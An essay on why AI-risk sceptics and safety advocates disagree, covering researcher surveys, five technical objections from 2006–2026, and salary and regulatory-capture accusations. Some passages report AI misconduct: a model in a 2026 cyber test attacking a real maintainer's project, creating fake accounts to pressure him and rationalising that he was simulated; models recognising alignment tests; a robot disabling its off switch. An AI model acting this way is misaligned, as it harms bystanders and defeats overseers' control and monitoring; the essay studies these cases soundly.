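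In February and March 2022, Vael Gates interviewed 97 machine-learning researchers, 92 of them chosen from people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML. Gates put two arguments to them, using the example of an AI that runs a company. The first was that a highly intelligent system will fail to pursue exactly what its designers intended, and that this is dangerous. The second was that such a system will have an incentive to stop people from shutting it off. For each argument, 55 of the 97 said at some point that it was valid.

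Thirty of the 55 people who accepted the argument about designers' intentions had never heard of AI alignment, the field that studies it. Those who had heard of alignment were only a little more likely to accept the argument, and many of them still disagreed.

The interviewees who rejected the arguments raised technical objections. Some expected engineers to solve the problem during normal development, or to catch faults in testing before release. Others said that nobody would give a system an objective that rewarded resisting shutdown, that people or other AIs would supervise it, or that humans don't share one another's goals perfectly either. Seventeen were more concerned about people misusing AI. A critic who attributed these objections to salary would still have to answer them.

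Five or six months later Gates wrote to 86 of the interviewees, and 82 replied. Just over half (42) said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 said it had led them to do something new in their work. This suggests that a long conversation has more effect than a short text. But Gates didn't ask which way their beliefs had moved. The effect was also more common among those who had not accepted the first argument (about 60 per cent) than among those who had (45 per cent), and some in the first group may have come away with better reasons for doubt.

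Incentives came up when Gates asked whether people would work on alignment themselves. Of the 55 with a recorded answer, 13 were potentially interested, and nearly all said they would first need to learn more, or need a more specific research question or some incentive. Others had different priorities and skills, or didn't see it as their problem. Career considerations clearly influenced what these researchers worked on, but their influence on beliefs is less clear. Academics were slightly more likely than company researchers to accept both arguments, but the difference was smaller than the margin of error.

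The interviews have weaknesses. Gates tended to skip some questions with sceptical interviewees to avoid frustrating them, and one person classified most of the answers. A more basic weakness is that unfamiliarity can itself be motivated. Researchers who would rather not find out that their work is dangerous can avoid the subject, and those who avoid it that firmly are unlikely to agree to an interview about it.

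The AI Impacts result is harder to reconcile with the idea that unfamiliarity causes scepticism. If it did, respondents who had hardly thought about smarter-than-human machines should have given much lower estimates. They gave the same median as everyone else, 5 per cent, and those who had thought about such machines a lot gave similar or somewhat higher numbers.

### Different pictures of AI

Field's respondents tended to hold one of two sets of opinions, which Field calls the "controllable tool" and "uncontrollable agent" views. Those who thought that future AIs would be tools without goals also tended to think that we could turn them off and that the risks were overstated. Those who expected advanced systems to develop a drive for self-preservation also tended to think that researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. The two views overlapped. Since 43 per cent of respondents agreed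 that the risks were overstated and 77 per cent agreed that researchers should be concerned about them, at least a fifth must have agreed with both.

Beliefs about the future of the technology mattered in the London survey too. Researchers who thought AGI inevitable were more likely than those who didn't to worry most about existential risk or alignment (5 per cent against 1 per cent), and less likely to worry about hype (2 per cent against 10 per cent). In Gates's interviews, what people worked on seems to have made some difference to their views. Among computer vision researchers, whose systems interpret images, 57 per cent never accepted the argument about designers' intentions, compared with 30 per cent of reinforcement learning researchers, who train systems to act in pursuit of a reward. This is only suggestive, since each group had about 20 people, and the two groups hardly differed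 over the argument about shutdown. But it fits Rayhawk's suspicion, on reading Kruel's interviews, that researchers extrapolate from the machines they know.

The salary argument is best tested by comparing AI experts with people who have nothing to lose if AI proves dangerous to build. Superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, come close. In a 2022 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, summarised by Grace and colleagues, 88 superforecasters gave a median probability of 0.38 per cent that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median among the AI experts was 3 per cent. So the people without careers in AI were more sceptical, which shows that scepticism doesn't require a salary from the industry. However, the superforecasters knew less about AI, and their accuracy on questions that resolve within a year or two may not extend to forecasts for 2100.

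In 2024 the institute published a second study, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, which brought together 22 people to find out what divided the two sides. The concerned group, all experts in relevant fields, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 per cent, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12 per cent. The participants discussed the risk at length and looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. Neither group moved much towards the other. They estimated that learning the answer to one of the best questions they found would narrow the gap of about twenty percentage points by only about one.

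Unfamiliarity can't explain a disagreement that persisted after so much discussion, and the sceptics weren't paid to build AI. The two groups disagreed much less about the distant future. The sceptics gave a 30 per cent chance, and the concerned group 40 per cent, that AI would severely harm humanity within the next thousand years, with outcomes such as extinction, a collapse in population or widespread misery. They disagreed mostly about how soon such harm could come.

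## 2012–2026: how technical objections were answered and what became of them

The machine-learning researchers Gates interviewed in 2022 mostly defended their doubts with technical objections. Sceptics had been raising similar objections with safety advocates for at least a decade. If advocates thought they already knew why sceptics disagreed, they may not have looked closely at what the sceptics said.

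If advocates filtered out objections because of who raised them, there should be signs of it. Advocates would respond to an objection by discussing the objector's motives, or wouldn't respond at all. They would dismiss a point when an outsider made it, then accept it from one of their own. A sound point would take many years to reach safety research. None of these signs is proof, because people also ignore objections that they find weak or have no time for. The clearest evidence would be a text in which somebody gives a critic's motives as the reason for not examining an argument that later turned out to be good.

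Five objections are documented well enough to trace from an early statement to 2026. Selecting them makes filtering harder to detect, because an objection that advocates had filtered out completely would have left little record.

### Tools without goals

In May 2012 Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* criticised the institute at length. A LessWrong reader reposted one part for separate discussion as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*. Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one, leaving the user to decide whether to drive it. Tools and agents both first calculate which action would score highest on some measure. A tool then explains the result to its user, while an agent carries out the action. Karnofsky argued that programmers could separate these two steps in nearly all existing software,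 so he expected general AI to work as a tool by default. He also argued that a tool would have no reason to deceive anyone, and that people could use it to study how to make agents safe.

Karnofsky complained that the institute's writings assumed AIs would be agents without arguing for it. Omohundro's paper on AI drives, for instance, defines an AI as a system that pursues goals by acting in the world. Kruel had made much the same complaint about the paper. Karnofsky considered the reply that people would build agents anyway, to gain power before their rivals did. He thought this called for security measures against reckless programmers, who would be unlikely to use a theory of Friendly AI even if they had one.

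Yudkowsky answered about a month later, in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*. He thanked Karnofsky for the "rare gift" of a detailed and well-meant critique, and did not speculate about his motives. His main argument was that "just show the user a plan" sounds safe only in English, because a programmer must still specify what makes a plan or an explanation good, and can get that wrong. He borrowed a reader's example in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program reports that death is certain and close, because it predicts that the patient will respond with suicide, which would eliminate the disease at no cost.

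He also argued that users would have to trust many plans without being able to verify them. If a program recommends a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, its users may be unable to check how the protein will fold. And he disputed Karnofsky's picture of ordinary software. Cars adjust their fuel mix and trading programs place orders within microseconds without human approval, which is often too slow or not worth the effort.

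Muehlhauser had already conceded that the institute had not addressed the tool idea clearly in writing, although he thought the objection was wrong. At least one reader dismissed Karnofsky as an amateur. Another wanted the institute to hire someone like him, and proposed proving that any sufficiently advanced tool is indistinguishable from an agent. Yudkowsky replied that he didn't believe this was true, but he did not completely deny that tools might be safer.

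Safety researchers took the idea up quickly. Bostrom discussed tool AIs in *Superintelligence* in 2014, and in 2019 Eric Drexler, at the Future of Humanity Institute, published a long report on AI as a collection of limited services. But Karnofsky's reception is weak evidence of how an unknown critic would have fared, because GiveWell advised donors, which gave the Singularity Institute a reason to be polite to him.

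Karnofsky was right that general AI could take the form of a tool. The chatbots of the early 2020s answered a question and waited for the next one, much more like Google Maps than the goal-driven planners in the institute's papers. But companies then gave the same kind of model access to other software and had it work alone on long tasks. A reader who discussed Karnofsky's objection in 2012 had predicted that "tools won't remain mere tools for long", because agents are faster and can do more.

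### A dangerous machine would understand what people mean

Yudkowsky had imagined an AI that learned to value smiling human faces and then filled the galaxy with tiny pictures of them. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard objected in 2006 that this AI could control a galaxy but couldn't tell a picture from a face. Kruel later made similar objections, and in 2017 Rodney Brooks argued that a program able to subvert human society would also understand the trouble it was causing.

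Richard Loosemore, an AGI researcher, developed the objection furthest. His *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation* attacked the example of a machine told to make people happy that puts everyone on a dopamine drip. He argued that its designers could include checking code to make it consult them whenever its plans seemed to conflict with their intentions. Yudkowsky had considered this and suggested that the machine might rewire the programmers' brains so that they approved. Loosemore asked why it would do so without first checking whether the rewiring was acceptable.

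He thought such scenarios depended on one kind of design, a logical reasoner that follows a written goal to the letter and never doubts its own conclusions. He expected general AI to work more like a neural network, balancing many weak constraints against one another, so that context would shape its goals as well as its beliefs. He wrote that nobody had built a general intelligence of the first kind, while about seven billion of the second kind, human beings, already existed. Humans are not an entirely reassuring example, though, because they often know exactly what others want and do something else.

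In 2013 Rob Bensinger, who later worked on MIRI's communications, replied to an earlier version of Loosemore's argument. He accepted that a superintelligence would understand its makers' wishes, perhaps better than they did, but denied that this would make it care about them. The programmers have to give the first, much simpler AI its goals, and they can't ask a superintelligence that doesn't yet exist how to do it. If they could write code that made an AI care about their true intentions, they would already have solved the problem. *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?* makes a similar reply to Loosemore's essay, in which the machine would listen to people's protests, understand them and carry on.

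This answers Hibbard well, because the disaster no longer requires a stupid machine, but it is a weaker answer to Loosemore's point about design, because it still depends on somebody writing the goal in code. Neither reply attributes the objection to anyone's motives.

In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method for training an AI system without writing down its goal. They trained a neural network to predict which of two behaviours a person would prefer, then trained a second system to do what the first predicted people would like. Developers later used this approach to train chatbots. It partly achieved what Loosemore had wanted, but it came from safety researchers working within machine learning and showed no obvious influence from him.

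Language models now usually understand what people mean by a request and mostly act on it. An incident in July 2026 was an unusually direct test of whether understanding is enough. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which summarises the incident in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), had been testing how well AI models could carry out cyberattacks. It gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 the task of retrieving a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access on and Anthropic's cyber safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting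 it. AISI says that no real-world harm resulted and that its staff contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the worst case in a simulation. They edited the summary of earlier work that the model relied on, adding up to 16 hints or statements that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. After about four additions, the model usually said, when asked separately, that an attack would be out of scope and would harm a real person. Even with all 16, it kept attacking in every sample. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Five other models, from Anthropic and OpenAI, also often attacked in situations where they said an attack would do harm, although for some this depended on how the researchers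 phrased the question.

So a system can correctly say what would harm people and then do it, as Bensinger had argued. But he imagined a machine that knows what its makers want and finds it irrelevant, and Mythos 5 doesn't fit that description exactly. While working, it often didn't reason about harm at all, or it stated on poor grounds that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI from a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, though human programmers who use such assistants keep these files too.

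Järviniemi and colleagues call this a form of motivated reasoning. They have better evidence than most people who have accused sceptics of it. Mythos 5 gave more invalid justifications than less capable Anthropic models, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. All the clearly invalid justifications they found also supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would allow the attack to continue.

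### Drives have to be built in

LeCun had told the BBC that nobody would build robots with human drives such as hunger or self-preservation. In September 2019, he and the neuroscientist Tony Zador published *Don't Fear the Terminator* (LeCun, 2019), which argues that AI has no survival instinct or impulse to dominate because it never had to evolve. When LeCun posted the article on Facebook, Russell, Bengio and others argued with him in the comments. A LessWrong member preserved the exchange as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*.

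Russell answered with a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A person nearby might switch it off, and the robot has a button that would disable the person. Suppose fetching the coffee gives a reward of 1, and *p* is the probability that the person switches the robot off first. The robot's expected reward is 1 − *p* if it leaves the button alone and 1 if it presses the button. So whenever *p* is above zero, the robot does best by pressing the button, even though it has no instinct for survival.

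LeCun replied that designers would add safeguards to the objective, which in the example means a penalty *c* for harming the person. Pressing the button is then worth 1 − *c*, and the robot leaves the person alone if *c* is greater than *p*. Zador objected that people would retaliate, which would also add a cost to pressing the button. Neither reply refutes Russell's mathematics, which was about a robot without such costs. Both raise the practical question of whether designers will remember to include the penalties that matter.

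LeCun thought it would take extraordinary stupidity to leave out safeguards, and compared a machine without them to a car without brakes. He said that if the safeguards failed, people could change the objective, attack the machine physically or use a second AI to neutralise it. Richard Mallah, another participant, answered that there are too many exceptions to list, and that developers are under commercial pressure to sell systems before they are safe enough.

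They then argued about Facebook, where LeCun was chief AI scientist. LeCun said that the company had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier, and presented this as the normal way to deal with bad side effects. Russell replied that Facebook had therefore given a very powerful system the wrong objective. Both had a point, since Facebook had made the mistake and had been able to correct it. LeCun said they still disagreed about the risk of accidentally building a system powerful enough to threaten humanity, with a bad objective that nobody can change. Bengio suspected that LeCun would accept a 99.9 per cent chance of solving the problem, while Russell wouldn't.

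The exchange was bad-tempered. Russell had told Vanity Fair that people had explained the coffee argument to LeCun "in very simple terms", and LeCun complained that Russell had called him stupid. But nobody in the thread used the salary argument against LeCun, even while arguing with him about his employer. Russell relied on a worked example, although he was attributing scepticism to tribalism in print that same autumn. Zador came closest to a bias argument, as he thought people imagine robots killing because humans so often choose killing as a solution.

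*Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence*, by a safety researcher who had been trying to prove mathematical results on the subject that summer, calls the debate "really, really confused". The reviewer doubts that it changed many minds, but thinks LeCun and Zador were right to ask why an objective that people choose must reward seeking power. The reviewer also thinks the participants should have discussed how likely seeking power is to be the best strategy, given what is known about an AI system's likely objectives. Safety researchers published the first formal results of this kind that December.

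Researchers were already working on parts of LeCun's answer. He said AI systems would need an objective that people could shape through training, which the 2017 work on human preferences was meant to make possible. Russell and colleagues had shown in 2016 that a robot uncertain about its objective can have a reason to let people switch it off, because it can learn something about what they want from their decision.

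The AISI incident supports Russell's claim that a machine can do harm without a built-in drive to dominate. Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5's behaviour probably came from pressure to complete the task, though their evidence is indirect. They weren't testing whether the model tried to preserve itself.

LeCun's confidence in repairs may also have some support. In a larger simulation with 100 scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an unrelated party in 60 per cent of runs. Its successor, Mythos 5.1, did so in 0.3 per cent, and Claude Opus 5.5 never did. One would expect this decrease if developers notice a fault and fix it. But the later Anthropic models also recognised more often that somebody was testing their alignment (whether they act as their developers intend), so Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the decrease was real improvement.

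### Nobody can make a system safe before knowing its design

Someone can expect AGI soon and still think it is too early for useful safety work. In an exchange that GiveWell (2011) published, Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who supported the Singularity Institute, told Karnofsky that he would like to see research on "tripwires", hidden mechanisms that would shut an AGI down if it behaved unexpectedly. Tallinn admitted that their value was hard to assess because nobody knew when they would be needed, and Karnofsky replied that this was exactly his issue.

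LeCun made the point more rudely in 2019, saying that until somebody had the beginnings of a design for an autonomous machine, "we are arguing about the sex of angels". Russell answered that people could see a fixed, mistaken objective would be a problem without knowing how a future system would achieve it. LeCun replied that current systems were not autonomous, because developers trained them in advance and they then carried out their tasks without regard to the objective. Bengio expected autonomous machines to be some way off but did not think it too early to start.

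Some of the early work supports the sceptics. In October 2013, according to Open Philanthropy's record of its conversation with MIRI, Paul Christiano was developing "probabilistic metamathematics", which had come out of a MIRI workshop. AI companies don't use it to train their models. Four years later Christiano was the lead author of the paper on learning from human preferences, a method that became a standard part of training AI models. He was as concerned about safety in 2013 as in 2017, but by 2017 he had neural networks on which to test a method.

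Other early ideas lasted better because they didn't depend on a particular design. After the 2026 incident, AISI began using language models to monitor its evaluations, which is roughly what Tallinn wanted tripwires to do. But the details couldn't have been worked out in 2011, without real systems to study. Anthropic concluded that its own monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour in a separate incident, because the model's faulty reasoning would have made its actions look legitimate.

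Safety researchers acted on the objection in 2016, when a group from Google, OpenAI and two universities published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a list of research problems for the machine learning of the time. In 2021, Yampolskiy nevertheless listed a related complaint, that safety researchers don't write code, under "biased objections". Of these five cases, this one comes closest to dismissing a sound point, but by then much of the field had been writing code for years.

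Designs for autonomous systems now exist, so the objection no longer applies to them. It could still apply to work on machines that function very differently from today's.

### The danger is too far off

Ng's 2015 comparison of AI risk to overpopulation on Mars is the shortest of the five objections and the one that drew the most discussion of motives. A LessWrong reader had attributed Etzioni's similar view to motivated cognition, and Russell discussed Ng's remark among the "forms of denial". But Russell and Harris also answered Ng's reasoning, arguing that a distant danger can still require long preparation.

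Advances in AI have since outdated the comparison between worrying about AI and worrying about overcrowding on an uninhabited planet. Companies now give AI models long tasks to carry out without supervision, and a government institute has had to investigate why one model attacked a stranger's software project.

Advocates lost little by rejecting Ng's advice to leave the problem for later. That doesn't make his forecast unreasonable for 2015, when informed people disagreed widely about dates, and it doesn't show that bias caused the forecast, as some suspected.

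### The five cases compared

| Objection | Main reply | Did advocates charge motives? | When safety research took it up | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI could be a tool without goals (Karnofsky, 2012) | "Show a plan" is hard to specify safely, and people will want agents | Not in Yudkowsky's reply | By 2014 | Tools proved possible, but companies turned them into agents |
| A capable AI would understand what people mean (Hibbard, 2006; Kruel, Loosemore and Brooks later) | It would understand and not care | Not in the replies to Loosemore | 2017, through work on human preferences | Models do understand, but don't always act accordingly |
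| Drives must be built in (LeCun, by 2017) | Almost any goal gives a reason to avoid being switched off | Not in the 2019 debate, where they questioned competence | Work on off switches by 2016, on power-seeking in 2019 | Models can do harm without such a drive; how well safeguards work remains disputed |
| Safety work is premature (Karnofsky, 2011; LeCun, 2019) | Some problems don't depend on the design | Yes, against a related complaint (Yampolskiy, 2021) | 2016 | Largely right about methods, less so about general ideas; designs now exist |
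| The danger is too distant (Ng, 2015) | Preparation may take a long time | Yes, but they also answered the argument | Already under discussion | Overtaken by progress |

### Why sound points may have been slow to spread

The understanding objection took longest to have an effect. Hibbard stated it in 2006, but the work on human preferences didn't come until 2017. Part of the delay was unavoidable, since neural networks in 2006 couldn't have learned much about what people wanted. But advocates could have considered sooner whether an AI might learn its goals from people instead of receiving them as code, and what would then go wrong.

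A commitment to models of ideal agents explains this better than suspicion of anyone's motives. Yudkowsky's reply to Karnofsky describes a specialist in Friendly AI as someone who reads the equations of AIXI, the ideal learning agent, and sees that it would try to seize control of its own reward. People trained to think this way tended to turn objections into questions about a utility function, a rule that scores every outcome. Bensinger did this with Loosemore's argument and left out the part about neural networks. He could have made this mistake, if it was one, without having a low opinion of Loosemore's character.

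The length of an objection also affected how people answered it. Karnofsky wrote at length and received a reply of several thousand words, while people answered Ng's joke with jokes about breathing on Mars. Many other objections appeared in interviews or short opinion pieces, so advocates had to guess at the reasoning behind them.

The two sides also had few shared forums. LeCun and Russell were among the best-known people in AI, yet their fullest exchange on the subject took place under a Facebook post. One LessWrong reader called this a terrible format for a public debate and said they would never have come across the exchange without a transcript. Loosemore's essay reached LessWrong's readers but probably few of the researchers building neural networks.

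The blogger titotal, a physicist who is sceptical of AI catastrophe, proposed a further explanation in a 2024 essay about "motivation gaps". People who think AI may kill everyone have an excellent reason to spend years writing about it, while those who find the idea implausible usually lose interest. The sceptics who do write about it often have some other quarrel with the advocates, so much of the criticism is hostile or lazy, even if better criticism is possible.

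This argument is also about motives, but it concerns who bothers to write and leaves open who is right. It fits some of these cases. Karnofsky studied the institute because GiveWell's job was to evaluate charities, and Kruel had given the institute money. If titotal is right, the amount of careful writing by advocates is poor evidence for their conclusion, because they would write more than sceptics whether or not the danger was real. But the argument doesn't explain the response to Loosemore, who did write at length. Advocates still mostly answered the part of his argument that they already had a reply to.

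Karnofsky's case is the strongest evidence against filtering, though the reservation about his influence over donors still applies. The 2019 debate also counts against it, because Russell had a theory about the psychology of AI researchers but didn't use it in place of a reply. The objection that safety work was premature is mostly evidence against filtering, because researchers changed what they worked on, though Yampolskiy's "biased objections" is slight evidence for it. Ng's case shows that people can question someone's motives and still answer the argument. Loosemore is the best candidate for an outsider whose good point was accepted only after insiders reached it in another way. But the replies to him don't mention motives, so his case is better evidence of insiders listening mainly to each other than of filtering as defined here.

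A handful of cases can't settle whether advocates filtered out sound objections. If they filtered out one in every five, someone who picked four sound objections at random would still have a 41 per cent chance (0.8 to the fourth power) of finding no filtering. These cases were also not picked at random. A better test would give safety researchers a large set of objections, remove the authors' names and employers from half the copies, and compare how seriously the researchers took each version.

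## 2023–2026: the same charges after AI companies began to warn of the risk

In May 2023 Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio also signed it, but LeCun, who was then at Meta and had shared the Turing Award with them for work on deep learning, did not.

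Altman, Hassabis and Amodei had as much money and reputation invested in AI as almost anyone, yet they affirmed the danger that, according to the salary argument, such people would fail to see. LeCun and Andrew Ng also had large stakes in AI but thought the fear misplaced. It was therefore no longer possible to predict which side someone would take from the fact that they profited from AI. An accuser could defend the argument by adding that warnings had become profitable, but then had to explain how a particular warning benefited the person who gave it.

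### Fear as advertising

One suggestion was that warnings help to promote the product. Yarrow Bouchard, a sceptic, set out the reasoning in 2026 in a discussion of *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* on the EA Forum, a website for the effective altruism movement. By this reasoning, exaggerating AI's dangers also exaggerates its abilities, which makes the companies look more valuable. Talk of danger also sounds more serious and believable than talk of utopia. Bouchard asked why people who think doom unlikely, and utopia therefore probable, never describe the utopia. Bouchard thought it silly to call the warnings a deliberate lie, but suspected that company staff had some bias towards talking up doom.

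Amodei is a counterexample, since he published a long essay in 2024 about how AI could cure most diseases and end much poverty. The dates also don't fit well with the claim that the warnings are advertising. Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence shortly before he co-founded OpenAI in 2015, when he had no model to advertise. He might still have gained from saying so, because some wealthy donors were already worried.

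The charge also assumes that the companies overstate what their systems can do, which has become harder to defend. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during security tests. Companies may still have the motive that critics suspect, since a true claim can also be good advertising. But if the abilities are real, pointing to that motive does little to reassure anyone.

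### Rules that keep rivals out

In May 2023, Altman told a US Senate committee that the government should license the most capable models. In October, Ng told the Australian Financial Review that some large technology companies were spreading fear of extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source AI, which anyone can download and modify. LeCun accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of attempting "regulatory capture", meaning they wanted to shape the rules to suit themselves. Hassabis rejected the accusation. Hinton replied to Ng that he had left Google to speak freely about the threat, and that this did not fit a conspiracy by large companies.

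A licensing system could well help large companies, since they can afford lawyers and compliance staff more easily than small ones. But LeCun's employer gave away its Llama models and would have suffered from restrictions on open release, and Ng ran a fund that invested in AI start-ups, so each side could point to the other's interest in the same rules.

The companies' responses to proposed legislation are better evidence of their motives. In 2024 California considered SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to take precautions against catastrophe. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic asked for amendments and then said that the benefits probably outweighed the costs. In 2025 Altman told senators that requiring government approval before a model's release would be disastrous. OpenAI's opposition is hard to reconcile with the charge that it warned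 of extinction in order to obtain regulation. It also makes the company's 2023 request for licences look less like a serious attempt to restrain itself.

In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist advising President Trump on AI, wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and damaging start-ups. Amodei answered that SB 53, a later Californian law that Anthropic had supported, exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million. The exemption is in the text of the law, and it is a good reply to the complaint about start-ups. Anthropic could still have gained a subtler advantage, because SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety policies and Anthropic already did so. But even if Anthropic benefited, this would not show that the danger was small.

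By November 2026 safety advocates were making the same accusation. The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026) reports that at least 80 researchers, executives and academics signed a "misanthropic statement", published as Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public. The statement accused Anthropic of lobbying for "self-serving regulation" and weakening its safety pledges. The physicist Max Tegmark, who signed it, said Anthropic's leaders warned in public that self-improving AI could cause extinction within a decade, while telling prospective investors that their work on it was a "competitive advantage".

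Sacks and the signatories both invoked regulatory capture, he to argue that people should worry less about AI and they to argue that people should worry more. Tegmark bases his version of the charge on a conflict between what Anthropic says and what it does. If he is right, Anthropic is reckless, but its warning could still be true.

### Paid to be alarmed

Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm invests heavily in AI, combined most of these charges in a June 2023 essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*. He borrowed the economist Bruce Yandle's distinction between Baptists, who supported bans on alcohol out of conviction, and bootleggers, who profited from the bans. His bootleggers included chief executives who wanted the government to protect them from competition. He put many AI safety researchers in the same group, writing that they "are paid to be doomers". He suggested that AI developers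 who warn about their own work are boasting about its importance, and compared some believers in AI risk to a cult.

Andreessen also objected on technical grounds, arguing that AI is code that people build and control, and that it doesn't want to kill anyone because it isn't alive. Russell's example of a coffee-fetching robot was a reply to this kind of argument, since the robot disables a person with no aim except to complete its task.

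A professional's pay affects how much to trust what they say, but so does an investor's stake. Andreessen stood to lose money if governments restricted AI, yet he did not suggest that readers should discount his reassurance. He also did not compare people paid to study the risk with people who knew as much but were not paid to study it. Hinton and Bengio, for example, did not earn their living from safety work when they began to warn of the risk.

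### Why engineers would build something that could kill them

Advocates now had to explain why people would overlook a danger to themselves as well as to strangers, since a machine that kills everybody also kills whoever builds it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, discussed this in *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

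Yudkowsky and Soares begin with incentives. A worried researcher at OpenAI may reason that somebody else will build superintelligence anyway, so refusing the work would hardly reduce the danger, while accepting it brings a salary of six or seven figures. They think there is some truth in this but call it "somewhat overdoing things". They quote Elon Musk, who said in 2025 that he had decided to take part because AI was coming whether he did or not.

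They give more weight to a culture that has become used to extreme risk. Amodei has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation at 10 to 25 per cent. They write that structural engineers aim for less than a one in 100,000 chance that a bridge will fail seriously over fifty years. Even the low end of Amodei's range is at least 10,000 times that. They also blame the optimism of people starting their first big project, and suspect that many executives accept the argument for danger without feeling that it concerns their own families.

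Yudkowsky and Soares's last explanation is selection. They say that some people in 2015 thought it might be very hard to make a superintelligence safe, but none of them founded OpenAI. On their account, the companies' leaders are therefore people who convinced themselves that it would be all right. Goertzel suggested the same kind of selection in his 2010 post on the "scary idea". A sceptic could accept this explanation but conclude instead that the people who knew most about building AI were the ones who found the argument for doom unconvincing.

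Yudkowsky and Soares mark much of this as guesswork, and they argue for the danger in the book before turning to psychology in the supplement, so their account isn't Bulverism. But because they are certain the true risk is far higher than Amodei's figure, they read the figure as something people say when they can't deny a risk but don't want to cause worry. People who think the risk is negligible read similar figures as scaremongering. Both readings explain why Amodei would misstate the number, but neither helps establish what it should be.

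### The Mechanize exchange

The most detailed argument about salaries came after Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) attacked the book in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. The three had founded Mechanize, a company that aims in the long term to enable the automation of all valuable work in the economy. Their essay opens, "Our critics tell us that our work will destroy the world."

Most of the essay is technical objections. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the training of AI to evolution, which selected humans for reproduction but produced people who use contraception and like ice cream. Barnett and colleagues reply that evolution can alter only the genome, whereas training adjusts every connection in a neural network, so its results should be easier for developers to predict. They also note that the alarming behaviour cited in the book's supplement, such as blackmail and praise of Hitler, looks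 human rather than alien. Finally, they argue that AI will pass through many stages between harmless and all-powerful, which gives developers time to find and correct faults.

They call the book's method "theology", meaning that it relies on untestable reasoning about imaginary beings. Unlike some earlier sceptics, they say it would be unfair to dismiss Yudkowsky and Soares simply as religious leaders, and they try to answer the arguments first.

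On 28 January 2026, after someone reposted the essay on the EA Forum, Nick Laing called its arguments reasonable but said of the founders, "I find it hard to read what they write in good faith." He would have been more open to the same arguments from researchers or philosophers who did not run such a company. This is very close to filtering, because Laing found no fault in the reasoning that would justify giving it less weight. He did dispute on its merits the essay's claim that the book offered no meaningful evidence.

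Bouchard replied that "the logic you presented cuts both ways". MIRI paid Yudkowsky $600,000 a year and Soares $235,000, and both would probably lose their jobs if they announced that the risk was very low. Bouchard argued that their experience was useful only for warning about AI, while Mechanize's founders could easily move into safety work. Bouchard meant to show how easy such accusations are to make, and later gave both sides the benefit of the doubt.

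Laing defended making an exception for tobacco companies, government propaganda and companies that accelerate AI. Bouchard replied that experts agree about tobacco and that tobacco companies have a documented history of deception, whereas treating AI companies the same way would mean ignoring most people who know the subject.

Matthew Barnett, one of the founders, thought it very unlikely that money had shaped Yudkowsky's views. He conceded that the charge was more plausible against himself, since he stood to profit far more, but said he had expressed the same doubts in hundreds of comments and posts since at least 2023, before he intended to start a company. He added that one essay would hardly affect his wealth, and that a dishonest person could have founded a company with a safety brand instead. Another commenter, Nick K., pointed out that this was mainly evidence against lying, because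 people who deceive themselves may accept losses to keep believing.

The dates are still useful evidence. If Barnett held his opinions before he had the stake, the stake can't have caused them, though it may make them harder for him to give up.

On 4 February, Bouchard regretted that only one comment had dealt with the essay's substance, while so many were about money. A few people did discuss it. On 29 January, Tristan Katz had argued that a superintelligence with ordinary selfish preferences would be dangerous enough, so it hardly matters whether its drives are alien. Another commenter answered the comparison with evolution by noting that developers set a network's connections through a simple training rule, which gives them much less control than the essay implies.

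### What MIRI's accounts show

Bouchard's figures are accurate. The table gives basic pay, without other benefits, from the tax filings collected in ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*.

| Year | Yudkowsky's pay | Soares's pay | Donations to MIRI | MIRI's spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $122,490 | $70,000 | $2.3 million | $1.8 million |
| 2021 | $166,490 | $129,916 | $25.8 million | $6.8 million |
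| 2022 | $188,233 | $166,575 | $1.6 million | $5.3 million |
| 2023 | $573,477 | $206,615 | $1.2 million | $6.9 million |
| 2024 | $599,970 | $236,614 | $0.6 million | $6.5 million |

Yudkowsky's pay roughly tripled between 2022 and 2023. By then he had been warning of extinction for about two decades, and in 2022 he was already writing that humanity would probably not survive, so the rise in pay can't have caused the belief.

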